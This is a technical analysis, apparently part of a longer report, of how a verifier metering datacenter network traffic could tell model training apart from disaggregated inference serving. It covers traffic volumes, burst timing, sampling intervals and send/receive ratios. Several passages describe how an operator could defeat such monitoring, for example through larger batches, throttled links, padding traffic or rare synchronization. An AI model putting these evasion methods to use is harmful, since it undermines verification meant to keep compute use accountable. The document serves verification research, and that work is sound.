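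Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. They replace part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them, often on other machines. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates communication time for a system that sends each token to nine experts, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Its figures imply 189 KB per token per layer, or 11.5 MB per token over 61 layers, which is more than 160 times the size of the token's KV cache. DeepSeek limits each token to four servers, so less than 11.5 MB per token crosses between servers.

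Training and serving both produce this expert traffic. Training moves two or three times as many bytes per token as prefill does, but it also does three or four times as much computation per token. A training GPU would therefore send about half to three quarters as much expert traffic per second as a prefill GPU. At a site serving such a model across many machines, cache transfers may be a small part of the total, and a verifier who measures only the total learns little about either cache transfers or gradient traffic.

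### Bytes per GPU and second

A meter on a network card shows a rate. If the 70-billion-parameter model takes 10 seconds per training step, each GPU sends 8.75 GB per step at an average of 0.88 GB per second. The *Prefill-as-a-Service* measurement for MiniMax-M2.5 at 32K tokens works out to 0.94 GB of cache per second for each GPU, which is 7% higher.

Ten seconds is a realistic step time. Li and colleagues estimate that training takes eight arithmetic operations per parameter and token: two for the forward pass, two for repeating it to save memory, and four for the backward pass. At half their peak speed, 32 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation would process about 280,000 tokens in ten seconds. Avesani and colleagues put the usual batch for a whole training run at one to ten million tokens, which is enough for 4 to 35 copies of the model, or roughly 110 to 1,100 GPUs. If the operator adds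 GPUs without enlarging the batch, each copy has fewer tokens to process, so the steps get shorter and the average rate rises.

The table shows the ratio of the calculated gradient rate to the cache rate for three ways of training the 70-billion-parameter model. A ratio of 1 means the average rates are equal, and a ratio above 1 means training sends more. The cache rates come from the same set of measurements, at 32K tokens. The gradient rates assume many copies of the model, with 32 GPUs per copy.

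| Model in prefill | Cache rate per GPU (GB/s) | 2-second step, plain all-reduce (4.4 GB/s) | 10-second step, plain all-reduce (0.88 GB/s) | 30-second step, ZeRO++ (0.11 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.94 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.52 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 34 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.07 | 60 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 0.06 | 72 | 14 | 1.8 |
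| Ring-2.5-1T | 0.04 | 108 | 22 | 2.7 |

With a 10-second step, training sends data at about the same rate as prefill of a dense model, and 7 to 22 times the rate of prefill of a hybrid model. But a slower run with compressed gradients sends about as much as the hybrids, and a tenth as much as MiniMax-M2.5. FSDP with a 10-second step would send 1.3 GB per second, 1.5 times as much as the plain all-reduce. Reused prefixes can also raise the cache rates well above those in the table.

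Pipeline traffic covers a similar range. In the 10-second example with four stages of eight GPUs, a GPU in a middle stage sends about 0.12 GB of activations and returning gradients per second, nearly the same as the cache rate of Qwen3.5-397B. If each GPU sends the whole activation instead of an eighth of it, the rate rises to 0.93 GB per second, again close to the cache rate of MiniMax-M2.5.

### When the two rates coincide

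A simple rule explains most of these results. Doubling a model's parameters doubles its gradient, but it also doubles the time needed to process the same text, so the average gradient rate stays where it was. With the eight operations per parameter and token from above, 16-bit gradients and many copies, the rate depends on only two quantities:

Gradient bytes per second and GPU ≈ operations per second and GPU ÷ (2 × tokens per copy per step)

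In the GPT-2 experiment, for example, each GPU processed only about 1,000 tokens between exchanges and sent an average of 0.32 GB per second. That is more than a third of the rate for the 70-billion-parameter example, although the model is about 550 times smaller. A low gradient rate therefore doesn't indicate that a site is training only a small model.

Prefill takes about two operations per parameter and token, and each token adds a fixed number of bytes to the cache. If training and prefill use the chips equally well, the chip's speed cancels out:

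Gradient rate ÷ cache rate ≈ parameters ÷ (cache bytes per token × tokens per copy per step)

The rule assumes that prefill machines are always busy, reuse no old caches, and handle prompts short enough that attention to earlier tokens takes little of the time. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule uses the total parameter count, because every expert has a gradient.

For a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the rates are equal at about 214,000 tokens per model copy in each training step, or 26 sequences of 8,192 tokens. This is an ordinary amount, so engineers could easily choose it without intending to hide anything.

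For DeepSeek-V3, the balance point is about 9.5 million tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of the training used batches of 15,360 sequences of up to 4K tokens, or about 63 million tokens per batch. If eight copies of the model shared such a batch, the gradient and cache traffic rates would be within 10% of each other. With more copies, training would send more data than the cache transfers.

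For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the balance point is about 620 million tokens per copy, far larger than any of these batches. Even if only two copies shared a batch of 63 million tokens, gradients would average about ten times the cache rate. Designs that reduce cache transfers therefore make training easier to spot by volume, as long as the site serves the model its operator declares.

### Published volumes for production training

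Accounts of large training runs tend to report shares, times or link speeds, and seldom total bytes. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a study of congestion in shared clusters, puts one training step of Llama 3 70B on 128 GPUs, with four copies of the model on 32 GPUs each, at 840 GB of data-parallel traffic and 48 GB of pipeline traffic.

The larger figure is 6.56 GB per GPU, exactly as the formula predicts. The smaller one also matches if each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens and a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. Both totals match so closely that they were probably calculated rather than measured, so they only weakly confirm the formulas. At half of peak speed, this step would take about 4.6 seconds on Hopper GPUs, and each GPU would average 1.4 GB of gradient traffic per second, 1.5 times the cache rate of MiniMax-M2.5.

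Li and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. They trained GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that measured volumes closely matched those calculated in advance. They also report on five unnamed models at a partner company, whose training used 384 to 1,664 GPUs and spent up to 20% to 55% of each step on communication. These figures are shares of time and include traffic inside servers, so they cannot be converted into bytes on the network.

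*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) traced the training of Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA model, on 2,048 H100 GPUs. Reduce-scatters accounted for 58.5% of the bytes in collective operations and all-gathers for 41.2%, so the software ran the two halves of the all-reduce separately. Groups with one GPU per server, whose traffic must go through network cards, carried 70.4% of the bytes. For this run, the formula gives about 20.6 GB of gradient traffic per GPU and step. The trace cannot confirm that number because the tool records only a sample of the operations. The reported results do not cover transfers between pipeline stages.

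The share of traffic that stays inside servers is uncertain. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, tensor parallelism made up more than 99% of all traffic. Zabreyko and colleagues list 35.8 TB of tensor-parallel traffic per step, over 40 times their data-parallel total. But Jia and colleagues found that internal links carried only 29.6% of collective bytes. Sampling may explain some of the difference, but probably not all. The disagreement matters for a verifier who meters whole GPUs, but much less for one who meters only the links between servers.

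*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a production cluster with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each eight-GPU server has eight 400-gigabit ports, which gives each GPU 50 GB per second. An average of 0.9 GB per second, whether from gradients or from cache, would use less than 2% of that. Training sends its data in bursts, and operators buy fast links to shorten them, so low average use is normal at a training site.

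In *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta (2025) write that data-parallel operations in training carry large volumes, while inference involves small to medium-sized messages, such as a few megabytes for each exchange between experts. That may be true of the serving systems they had in mind, but a cache transfer can be several gigabytes. A verifier who used their description as a rule would label split serving with a dense model as training.

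### What average volume can establish

An average is most useful when the operator has declared a model with a small cache. Suppose the operator claims to run prefill for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each GPU sends 0.88 GB per second. At 890 bytes per token, each GPU would have to process almost a million new tokens per second. A Hopper GPU at half its peak speed could do that only if the model used about 250 million parameters per token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. Unless the site reuses old caches on a huge scale, most of those bytes must be something other than KV cache.

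The same reading is almost no help in distinguishing training from serving if the declared model is Llama 3.3 70B. It would mean that each GPU processes about 2,700 prompt tokens per second, which a Hopper chip can do at less than 40% of its peak speed. Training at a normal pace would therefore produce no more traffic than honest serving could.

A low average rate does not rule out training either, because the operator can lower it by choosing a larger batch. DeepSeek raised its batch size from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences early in the V3 run. On the same GPUs, a batch five times as large makes each step take about five times as long, which cuts the average rate of gradient traffic to about a fifth.

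Each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model would need to process about 6 million tokens per step to bring its gradient traffic down to the cache rate of Ring-2.5-1T, the lowest in the table. A batch as large as DeepSeek's would be enough for ten such copies, or 320 GPUs, which would exchange gradients once every three and a half minutes. A batch that large might slow the model's learning, but it would require no new training method. Methods designed to communicate rarely can reduce the traffic much further.

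## When the bytes move: the shape of a burst

A site that serves dense models can send about as much data on average as one that trains, but with different timing. Serving moves a cache when a user submits a prompt, while training repeats the same sequence of operations thousands of times. How clearly this difference shows depends on the transfer software and how often the meter takes a reading.

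### Pulled transfers

In a pulled transfer, the decode node fetches the whole cache after prefill has ended. vLLM works this way by default when it uses NIXL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between machines. vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide* and vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*, an article by AMD and Embedded LLM about a similar connector for AMD chips, describe these steps:

1. A proxy, the program that receives users' requests, forwards the prompt to a prefill node and asks for only one token of output.
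2. The prefill node computes the cache, keeps it in GPU memory and replies with the locations of the cache blocks.
3. The proxy forwards the request and the locations to a decode node.
4. The decode node reserves memory, and its network card reads the blocks from the prefill node. Until they have all arrived, the decode scheduler skips the request.
5. The decode node notifies the prefill node that it can free the blocks, and starts generating the answer.

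The delay between steps 2 and 4 varies. The prefill node holds the blocks for 30 seconds by default, and the decode node keeps extending this period while the request waits in its queue. On a busy service, a transfer can therefore start seconds after its prefill ended, and a verifier who matches transfers to prefill logs has to allow for this delay.

vLLM also has a variant in which the prefill node does the sending. According to vLLM's *NIXL push-mode KV transfer*, the decode node sends the addresses of the memory it has reserved, and the prefill node writes the finished blocks there. The write still waits for prefill to end, so a meter would record the same burst as in a pulled transfer.

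### Layer-wise transfers

By default, AMD's connector sends the cache layer by layer during prefill, as Mooncake does. The proxy contacts both nodes at the same time, the decode node reserves memory, and the prefill node writes each layer's blocks into that memory as soon as they are ready. If the link keeps up, only the last layer's blocks are left to send when prefill ends.

Yoon and Yu give a formula for the transfer's share of the time to the first token: max(0, 1 − S/D), where D is the number of bytes per second that prefill produces for each GPU and S is the number the link can carry. A link that is faster than prefill therefore adds nothing. They also inserted artificial delays into a system with two H100 GPUs. A delay that ran alongside prefill did not affect the user if it was shorter than the prefill, while a delay after prefill added roughly its full length to the wait.

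Layer-wise transfer does not always spread the bytes evenly over the prefill. When AMD's connector processes a long prompt in chunks, it holds the blocks until the last chunk, so most of the prefill passes without traffic and a large burst follows. Reusing a cache can instead shift traffic toward the start. The scheduler that Yoon and Yu propose sends the stored prefix when prefill starts and the cache for the new tokens at the end, so for a coding agent with a long context, nearly all the bytes would move early.

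Operators have no strong reason to prefer one transfer method over the other. In AMD's test, a server with eight MI300X GPUs received eight requests per second, each with a 2,000-token prompt. Layer-wise transfer met both latency limits for 73 of 100 requests, and pulled transfer met them for 70. The gap could be larger on slower links between servers, but a verifier should expect to find both methods in use.

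### One request on the wire

The cache for an 8,192-token prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model is 2.68 GB, and a 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second. A single link carrying a pulled transfer is idle during prefill, runs at full speed for 54 milliseconds and is then idle again. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives a consistent 26 milliseconds for a prompt half as long, and 1.4 milliseconds if the same cache moves over NVLink. When eight network cards share the 8,192-token transfer, each is busy for less than 7 milliseconds.

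With layer-wise transfer, the traffic is a series of pulses. If prefill takes one second, each of the 80 layers takes 12.5 milliseconds and produces 33.6 MB, which the link can send in 0.67 milliseconds. A meter would record 80 short pulses at regular intervals. The link would still be busy for a total of 54 milliseconds and idle for about 95% of the second.

Each pulse consists of many smaller messages. *LMCache* (2025) notes that each of vLLM's 16-token blocks covers only one layer. For this model a block is 64 KiB, so the request fills 40,960 of them. UCCL's *Everything You Want to Know about KV Cache Transfer Engine* (2025) puts the typical message size at 256 KB to 1 MB, which suggests that transfer software often combines neighboring blocks.

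Flow records may not show individual transfers. AMD's connector opens an RDMA session the first time two instances exchange data and reuses it for every later request, so a logger that defines a flow by its addresses and ports could record hours of separate transfers as one flow. Lin and colleagues propose a system that opens a new connection for each cache, which would give the verifier one record per transfer.

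The length of a burst also depends on other traffic. Data-center switches usually choose a path for each flow by hashing its addresses and ports, regardless of its size, so two large transfers can land on the same link and each take twice as long while other links are idle. Lin and colleagues calculate that the cache for 100,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would fill a 400-gigabit link for 960 milliseconds even without such a collision. In their simulation of 16 GPUs, a method that avoids collisions cut the average transfer time by up to 27%. A verifier who knows the size of a cache can therefore calculate the shortest possible burst, but the actual burst may be much longer.

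### Measured bursts

The Mooncake team measured real transfers between two servers, each with eight H800 GPUs and eight network cards. Together the cards could in theory carry 200 GB per second. The servers ran Qwen3-8B, a small dense model, and handled one request at a time without reusing old caches.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Cache size | Transfer time (ms) | Speed (GB/s) | Time to first token (ms) |
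|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20 MB | 0.54 | 36.5 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 146 MB | 1.50 | 95.2 | 67 |
| 8,192 | 1.13 GB | 8.84 | 127.6 | 212 |
| 32,768 | 4.50 GB | 31.65 | 142.3 | 750 |

The peak of 142 GB per second is 71% of the theoretical maximum. Short prompts reach much lower speeds because fixed overhead takes up most of the transfer time. At 8,192 tokens, the transfer takes only 4% of the time to first token. The cache appears to have moved in one piece, since a layer-wise transfer would have been spread over most of the prefill. Mooncake's production system transfers the cache layer by layer, so a verifier cannot infer the shape of the burst from the developer's name.

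Other measurements show how much transfer speed depends on the software. vLLM (2026) reports an average of 194 GB per second for fetching large stored prefixes on servers with eight 400-gigabit cards, about half of what the cards could carry. UCCL compared four transfer programs on a single 400-gigabit card. NIXL and UCCL's own program were fastest at most message sizes, while Mooncake's did not reach full speed even with 100 MB messages until the testers adjusted its settings. UCCL has an interest in this ranking, but the test shows that the same cache sent through the same card can produce bursts with different peak rates and durations.

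The comparison also included NCCL, the NVIDIA library that training software commonly uses for all-reduces. At the usual message sizes, NCCL was 30 to 50% slower than the fastest programs, but it can also carry cache transfers, so finding it on a serving machine is not evidence of training.

### Whether the GPU or the link sets the pace

Hadi Salim and colleagues argue that GPUs produce cache faster than any link can carry it, so the link is always the bottleneck. If they are right, a meter on a busy service would show a link running at full capacity almost all the time instead of these short bursts. Their argument contradicts the finding of Mitra and colleagues at NVIDIA that existing networks have enough bandwidth.

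Much of the disagreement comes from how long each study assumes prefill takes. Hadi Salim and colleagues sent real data over a 100-gigabit link between two servers, but emulated the GPUs with a program that waits for a set time per layer. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, they assumed 80 microseconds for a sliding-window layer and 120 for a full-attention layer. These values reflect memory bandwidth and the overhead of starting a transfer, but leave out most of the arithmetic of prefill.

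A 30,000-token prompt, the length used in the comparison, needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations on a model with 31 billion parameters. One H100 running at half its peak speed would take almost four seconds to do them. At 120 microseconds per layer, even a model with 100 layers would finish prefill in 12 milliseconds, less than 1/300 of that time. With a realistic prefill time, the link would have far longer to carry the same cache.

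The NVIDIA study estimated prefill times with a detailed performance simulator and assumed layer-wise transfer. It used DeepSeek-R1, whose latent attention produces a small cache, and current Blackwell GPUs in a data center with ample bandwidth. These choices make it easier for the network to keep up. Still, the measurements in *Prefill-as-a-Service* support the NVIDIA result even for dense models, as long as the prompt is new. The model that produced cache fastest needed less than 2% of a 400-gigabit link per GPU.

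Links can still become the bottleneck when the prefill node reuses old caches. Yoon and Yu modeled this for coding agents whose full context moves to a new decode machine. With a full 400-gigabit link for each GPU, the transfer accounts for 5% of the average time to the first token. The share rises to 19% if congestion halves each GPU's bandwidth, and to 31% if it cuts the bandwidth to a third.

A verifier could therefore see either pattern at an honest site. New prompts on fast links produce short bursts with long gaps, while agent workloads on a crowded network can keep links busy for long stretches.

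### From one request to thousands

Studies of serving usually assume that requests arrive as a Poisson process, meaning that they come independently of one another at a constant average rate. *SARA* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to model the link as a queue. Caches arrive at random and cross the link one at a time, and larger caches take longer.

If prompt lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short prompts and few long ones, the model gives a simple formula for the bandwidth that a service needs:

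Bandwidth ≥ requests per second × average cache + (average cache ÷ time limit) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share on time))

The first term covers the average load, and the second is spare capacity for moments when several caches arrive together. Suppose the average cache is 2.68 GB and the operator wants 95% of transfers to finish within half a second. At 10 requests per second, the service needs 26.8 + 16.1 = 42.9 GB per second, and the link is in use 62% of the time. At 100 requests per second, the second term is still 16.1 GB per second, so the service needs 284 GB per second and the link is in use 94% of the time. A large service can therefore run its links at a steadier and higher load than a small one.

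Long documents and agent sessions make prompt lengths more uneven. Liu and colleagues model these lengths with a log-normal distribution, which multiplies the spare capacity by about e^(σ²) ÷ 2, where σ measures the spread. The factor is 1.4 for σ = 1 and 27 for σ = 2. In simulations and hardware tests, the framework predicted latencies with an average error below 5%, although errors were larger for the slowest few percent of requests.

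Qin and colleagues published a one-hour trace of 23,608 real requests to Kimi, or 6.6 per second, with an average prompt of 8,590 tokens. They replayed the trace on a stand-in model with the design of Llama 2 70B, which has the same number of cache bytes per token as the 70-billion-parameter example. If every request sends its full cache, transfers average 2.8 GB per request and 18 GB per second, or 37% of the capacity of one 400-gigabit link. The trace is a sample, so Kimi's total traffic was larger.

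The same assumptions show how bursts merge into a steady load as a meter adds them up. If a service receives λ requests per second and the meter adds up the bytes over T seconds, the readings typically deviate from their average by:

Relative deviation ≈ √((1 + c²) ÷ (λT))

Here c is the standard deviation of the cache sizes divided by their mean, which is 1 for an exponential distribution. With c = 1 and 100 requests per second, one-second readings vary by 14% and 15-second readings by 3.7%. A log-normal distribution with σ = 2 raises the 15-second figure to 19%, because a few very large caches dominate the total.

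After this averaging, the remaining variation comes mainly from user demand, which rises and falls over the day. But real requests are not fully independent. An agent sends its next prompt as soon as a tool returns a result, so its requests come in runs. The operator's own rules can also make traffic rise and fall, independently of user demand. Moonshot AI at one point rejected requests early when it expected the decode nodes to be full, and Qin and colleagues found that a simple version of this rule made the load fluctuate.

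Traffic can also shift between machines while the total stays steady. Yoon and Yu found that in Alibaba's production data, the least busy decode instance in a group changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute windows. A scheduler that sends new requests to the least busy instance would keep moving traffic from one pair of machines to another.

### The on–off pattern of training

Li and colleagues recorded how much data one GPU sent over time while they trained a 145-billion-parameter GPT model. The traffic switched on and off at regular intervals, and the GPU computed during the off periods.

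The pattern follows from how the software divides the work. It splits the batch into m micro-batches and sends each through the pipeline once forward and once backward, which makes 2m blocks of traffic per step. Each block contains several tensor-parallel exchanges and one transfer between pipeline stages. After the last block, the copies of the model exchange gradients in an all-reduce. With p pipeline stages, the length of a step is roughly:

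Step time ≈ (m + p − 1) × time per micro-batch + all-reduce time

The p − 1 accounts for the time when some stages have no work because the pipeline is filling or emptying.

The formulas of Li and colleagues predict timing as well as volume. They calculate computation and communication times from the model's design, the way the work is divided and benchmarks of the hardware. In tests with eight GPT models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, on three families of NVIDIA GPUs, the predictions were about 95% accurate when compared with measured times. The error was 8 to 10% for a small mixture-of-experts model, where each token's route depends on the text. A verifier who knows an operator's configuration could therefore predict the rhythm of a training run without having observed it before.

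A meter between servers would miss much of the recorded pattern, because tensor-parallel exchanges, which normally stay inside a server, took up 85 to 99% of the communication time. Pipeline transfers and the all-reduce took about 1% of each step. Most of the experiments used two copies of the model, although the researchers argue that adding copies would change little.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, suppose each copy of the model runs on four pipeline stages of eight GPUs, a step takes 10 seconds, and each of 34 micro-batches holds one sequence of 8,192 tokens. A GPU in a middle stage then sends only two kinds of traffic between servers. It sends 68 small pipeline messages per step, about one every 0.15 seconds, and each takes a third of a millisecond on a 400-gigabit link. Once per step it also sends 8.75 GB of gradients, which fills the link for 175 milliseconds.

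One of these bursts alone would not alarm a verifier at a serving site, because the gradients are as large as the cache for a prompt of about 26,700 tokens, and a pulled transfer of that cache over the same link would take just as long. The sign of training is a burst of the same size every 10 seconds. Some training software starts the all-reduce during the backward pass, which makes the burst longer and lowers its data rate but doesn't change the interval.

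When a meter adds up many links, all-reduce traffic keeps its on–off pattern because the GPUs of all model copies send at nearly the same time. Cache transfers for different users are not synchronized, so their bursts overlap and the combined traffic is smoother.

Regularity alone does not prove training, though. A busy prefill node may work through its queue in chunks of 2,048 tokens. At the speed assumed earlier, it would finish a chunk and produce 0.67 GB of cache about every quarter of a second. The timing would be less regular than in training, because later chunks of a long prompt take longer as they attend to more earlier tokens, and the pattern stops whenever the queue empties. The traffic would also lack the large exchange that ends each training step. However, a test that looks only for repetition could still mistake it for a series of micro-batches.

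### What a monitor sees at different sampling intervals

Most meters report the bytes sent since the last reading, so any detail shorter than the sampling interval disappears. Detecting a repeating pattern reliably takes more than two readings per repetition. One-second readings can show such a pattern in training traffic only if each training step lasts longer than two seconds, and 15-second readings only if each step lasts longer than 30 seconds.

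Calculated readings for the 70-billion-parameter model show the effect. The serving column gives the total for the whole site, assuming 100 requests per second, an average cache of 2.68 GB, exponentially distributed prompt lengths and a separate 400-gigabit link for each transfer. The training columns leave out the small pipeline messages.

| Sampling interval | Training, 10-second step | Training, 2-second step | Serving, 100 requests per second |
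|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 175 full readings in a row, every 10 seconds | 175 full readings in a row, every 2 seconds | Varies by about 43%, without a fixed rhythm |
| 1 second | One high reading in ten | One high reading in two | Varies by about 14% |
| 15 seconds | Alternates between one and two bursts per reading (±33%) | Seven or eight bursts per reading (±7%) | Varies by about 4% |

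With one reading per millisecond, a verifier can see the length of each burst and distinguish pulled transfers from layer-wise ones. A pulled 8,192-token cache on one link fills about 54 readings in a row. A layer-wise transfer shows a pulse in every twelfth or thirteenth reading, with nothing in between. The pipeline messages of a training run are also visible at this interval.

In one-second readings, the two transfer methods look almost the same, but training with 10-second steps is still distinguishable. A single link that carries one 8,192-token cache every three seconds on average would have about the same average traffic as a training GPU. About 72% of its readings would show nothing, and 24% would show one cache. Its high readings would come at random, while the training GPU's would come every ten seconds.

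Readings taken every 15 seconds, a common monitoring interval, don't show the true rhythm of either training run. With 10-second steps, the readings alternate in a 30-second cycle created by the meter, because a 15-second window contains one or two bursts depending on where it starts. With 2-second steps, training traffic looks almost constant, varying by only 7%. Traffic at a serving site with about 30 requests per second varies by the same amount, and traffic at a larger site varies less. A verifier could no longer tell training from serving by the size of the fluctuations alone. Some real meters, such as the switch counters in the *SAKURAONE* study, use even longer intervals.

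Recording traffic over several days can help tell the two apart, because cache traffic should follow user demand while a training run continues through the night. But an operator can fill quiet hours with batch jobs such as summarizing archives, which would make genuine serving traffic look steady too. Training traffic is also not perfectly constant, because runs stop for failures and restarts.

Faster sampling is less useful for detecting training methods that exchange gradients only once every several hundred steps. With 10-second steps and one exchange every 500 steps, each GPU would send a burst about every 83 minutes. Even a meter that samples every millisecond would record each burst only as a transfer the size of a long prompt's cache, one among thousands on a busy service. To find the repetition, the verifier would need many hours of records and a way to pick out bursts of exactly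 the same size.

An operator who trains in the ordinary way can weaken the pattern by limiting the speed of the network cards. At a tenth of full speed, the all-reduce in the 10-second example would take 1.75 seconds instead of 0.175, making each step about 16% longer if the exchange does not overlap with computation. The burst would no longer run the link at full speed, but it would still occur once per step.

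Reading a meter every millisecond produces 86 million values per link per day, or about 0.7 GB at eight bytes each, compared with 5,760 values at 15-second intervals. A verifier can catch ordinary training without recording continuously, provided that the operator cannot predict when the recording will happen. Five minutes at 1 millisecond would cover 30 steps of the 10-second example, enough to establish the rhythm.

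## Which way the bytes flow, and between which machines

A meter that reports every 15 seconds is too slow to show the rhythm of most training runs, but it still shows how many bytes a machine sent and how many it received. In the simplest split service, the KV cache travels only from prefill nodes to decode nodes, while machines that train together send about as much as they receive. A verifier can compare the two totals with ordinary counters. The monitoring program that Sarbakysh and Moskvin wrote for their bandwidth experiments already logged sent and received bytes separately.

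### Who starts a transfer and where the data goes

RDMA lets either side start a transfer. In a read, which is the default for vLLM's NIXL connector, the decode node's network card sends a short request and the prefill node's card returns the data. In a write, the prefill node's card sends the data and receives only short acknowledgments. Calabria and colleagues assume writes in their IETF test procedures.

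*fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the AI search company Perplexity runs in production. Like AMD's connector, it writes each layer's cache into memory that the decode node has reserved. The decode node detects the end of the transfer without a separate message, by counting writes until they reach the expected number.

In all these systems, gigabytes of KV-cache data go from prefill to decode, and only requests, acknowledgments and status messages go back. A verifier therefore needs byte counts for each direction. If a log lists only which machine started each exchange, the decode node will appear as the origin of every read, and a verifier could wrongly conclude that the data flows from decode to prefill.

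### The direction ratio

One number captures the balance for one machine over a time window:

Direction ratio = (bytes sent − bytes received) ÷ (bytes sent + bytes received)

A machine that only sends scores +1, one that only receives scores −1, and one that does both equally scores 0.

A prefill node that handles an 8,192-token prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model receives a few tens of kilobytes and sends 2.68 GB of cache, so it scores almost exactly +1. The decode node receives that cache and sends out a short text, so it scores close to −1.

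In a ring all-reduce, each GPU receives as much from one neighbor as it sends to the other. With many copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU sends and receives 8.75 GB per training step, so the ratio is 0. Fully sharded training also stays near 0, because its all-gathers and reduce-scatters are also balanced. A larger batch or less frequent synchronization reduces the bytes transferred but doesn't change the balance.

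In training, every pipeline stage scores about 0. The first stage sends activations forward and receives gradients of the same size, and the last stage receives activations and sends gradients back. A serving pipeline has no returning gradients, so its first stage scores near +1 and its last near −1. A middle stage in serving sends as much as it receives, so it scores 0, as in training.

### When expert traffic hides the cache

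The ratio works less well when a machine also exchanges other data. Suppose a prefill node sends 10 GB of cache and, in the same period, sends and receives 30 GB of expert-parallel traffic, which carries tokens to experts on other machines and back. In total it sends 40 GB and receives 30 GB, so its ratio is 10 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.14. In general, a node that sends K bytes of cache and exchanges E bytes in each direction has a ratio of K ÷ (K + 2E).

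For DeepSeek-V3, the score can be much lower. The published estimates imply 70 KB of cache and 11.5 MB of expert traffic per token. A prefill GPU would score 0.003 if the meter counted all the expert traffic, and 0.03 if it counted only a tenth of it.

Uneven expert traffic can produce a ratio that large without any KV-cache transfer. In DeepSeek's estimate, the data an expert returns for each token is twice the size of the data it receives, so a GPU whose experts handle more tokens than average sends more than it receives. If they handle 20% more, the ratio is about 0.03.

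The verifier can avoid much of this problem by measuring traffic at the boundary of a group of machines. In one reference layout from Calabria and colleagues, prefill and decode machines connect to separate switches, and each expert group's traffic stays on one switch or a few. The links out of the prefill group would then carry mostly cache. In the example above, the 30 GB would stay inside the group, and the ratio at the boundary would be close to +1. Training that spans several groups would still score near 0 at the boundary, but a training run that fits inside one group would not show up there at all.

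An operator can also distort the ratio by sending meaningless data in one direction. A training GPU that exchanges 8.75 GB each way per step needs only 2.9 GB of padding per step to reach 0.14, the score of the honest prefill node in the example. It needs 157.5 GB per step to reach 0.9. A 400-gigabit link can carry that if steps last 10 seconds, but the GPU would be sending almost 17 GB per second. Prefill of new prompts produces far less, although an operator could explain the rate by claiming to serve coding agents with reused caches.

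Real cache transfers can mask infrequent training synchronization. Suppose a GPU divides its time between prefill and training, sends an average of 0.17 GB of cache per second, and both sends and receives 8.75 GB of gradients once every 83 minutes. Over that period it sends about 850 GB of cache and scores 0.98. The received total is more revealing than the score, because a node that only prefills new prompts should receive almost nothing, while this one receives 8.75 GB.

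### How machines find their partners

In a split service, prefill nodes only send KV-cache data and decode nodes only receive it. A router chooses a decode node for each request, so the links in use keep changing.

Ojewale proposes a scheduler, NetKV, to make this choice. For each decode instance with enough free memory, it adds up the expected transfer time, the wait in the queue and the time for the first decode step, then picks the instance with the lowest total. The transfer time depends on how much of the cache the instance already holds and how busy the path is.

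In one of Ojewale's examples, a 32,000-token prompt produces 10 GB of cache. A decode instance in the same pod already holds half of it, and an instance in another pod holds 90%. Another transfer is using the nearer path, so 2.5 GB per second is available on both paths. Sending the missing 5 GB to the nearer instance would take 2 seconds, and sending the missing 1 GB to the farther one would take 0.4 seconds, so the transfer goes to the other pod. If the load or the stored prefixes change, the next similar prompt could go elsewhere.

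The simulated cluster has 4 prefill and 12 decode instances, so there are 48 possible pairs. Each transfer uses four parallel GPU-to-GPU flows. Most of NetKV's improvement came from its fixed map of which machines are close together, which shifted many transfers to decode instances in the same pod as the prefill instance. With such a scheduler, a verifier would see partners change from request to request, but some pairs would appear much more often than others.

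ARK, the collision-avoidance system of Lin and colleagues, selects only the path a transfer takes through the switches and leaves the pairing of prefill and decode GPUs to the serving software. It can do this because the transfer's destination, size and start time are known once prefill ends. In their simulation, each transfer carries between 125 MB and 6.7 GB from one of 8 prefill GPUs to one of 8 decode GPUs, paired at random. At 25 requests per second, random pairing would use about 79% of the 64 possible pairs within four seconds. A ring all-reduce among the same 16 GPUs would use the same 16 one-way links in every step.

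Licker and colleagues explain that the usual libraries for collective operations require a fixed list of members that start together and agree on the order of operations. Machines in a training job therefore keep the same communication partners, and the list normally changes only when a machine fails or the operator restarts the job. Expert-parallel training connects many more pairs of members than a ring does, and the volume on each link varies with the text, but the group's membership stays the same and every member both sends and receives.

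Changes in which machines exchange data are weaker evidence at a small site. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, tests one model on a single prefill node and a single decode node, so only one pair is possible. The example proxy in vLLM's guide assigns requests to machines in a fixed rotation, so the links change in a regular order. In the optical network that Yoon and Yu propose, the scheduler reuses existing connections where it can, and an agent's next request goes to the same decode instance 92% of the time.

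The traffic pattern also depends on whether it is measured per GPU or per node. In Perplexity's system, the GPUs of a prefill node can all hold the same compressed cache if the model uses latent attention. The software then pairs prefill and decode GPUs at random to spread the load, so a verifier with a meter on each GPU would see the pairings change even when the same prefill and decode nodes always work together.

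### Machines that both send and receive caches

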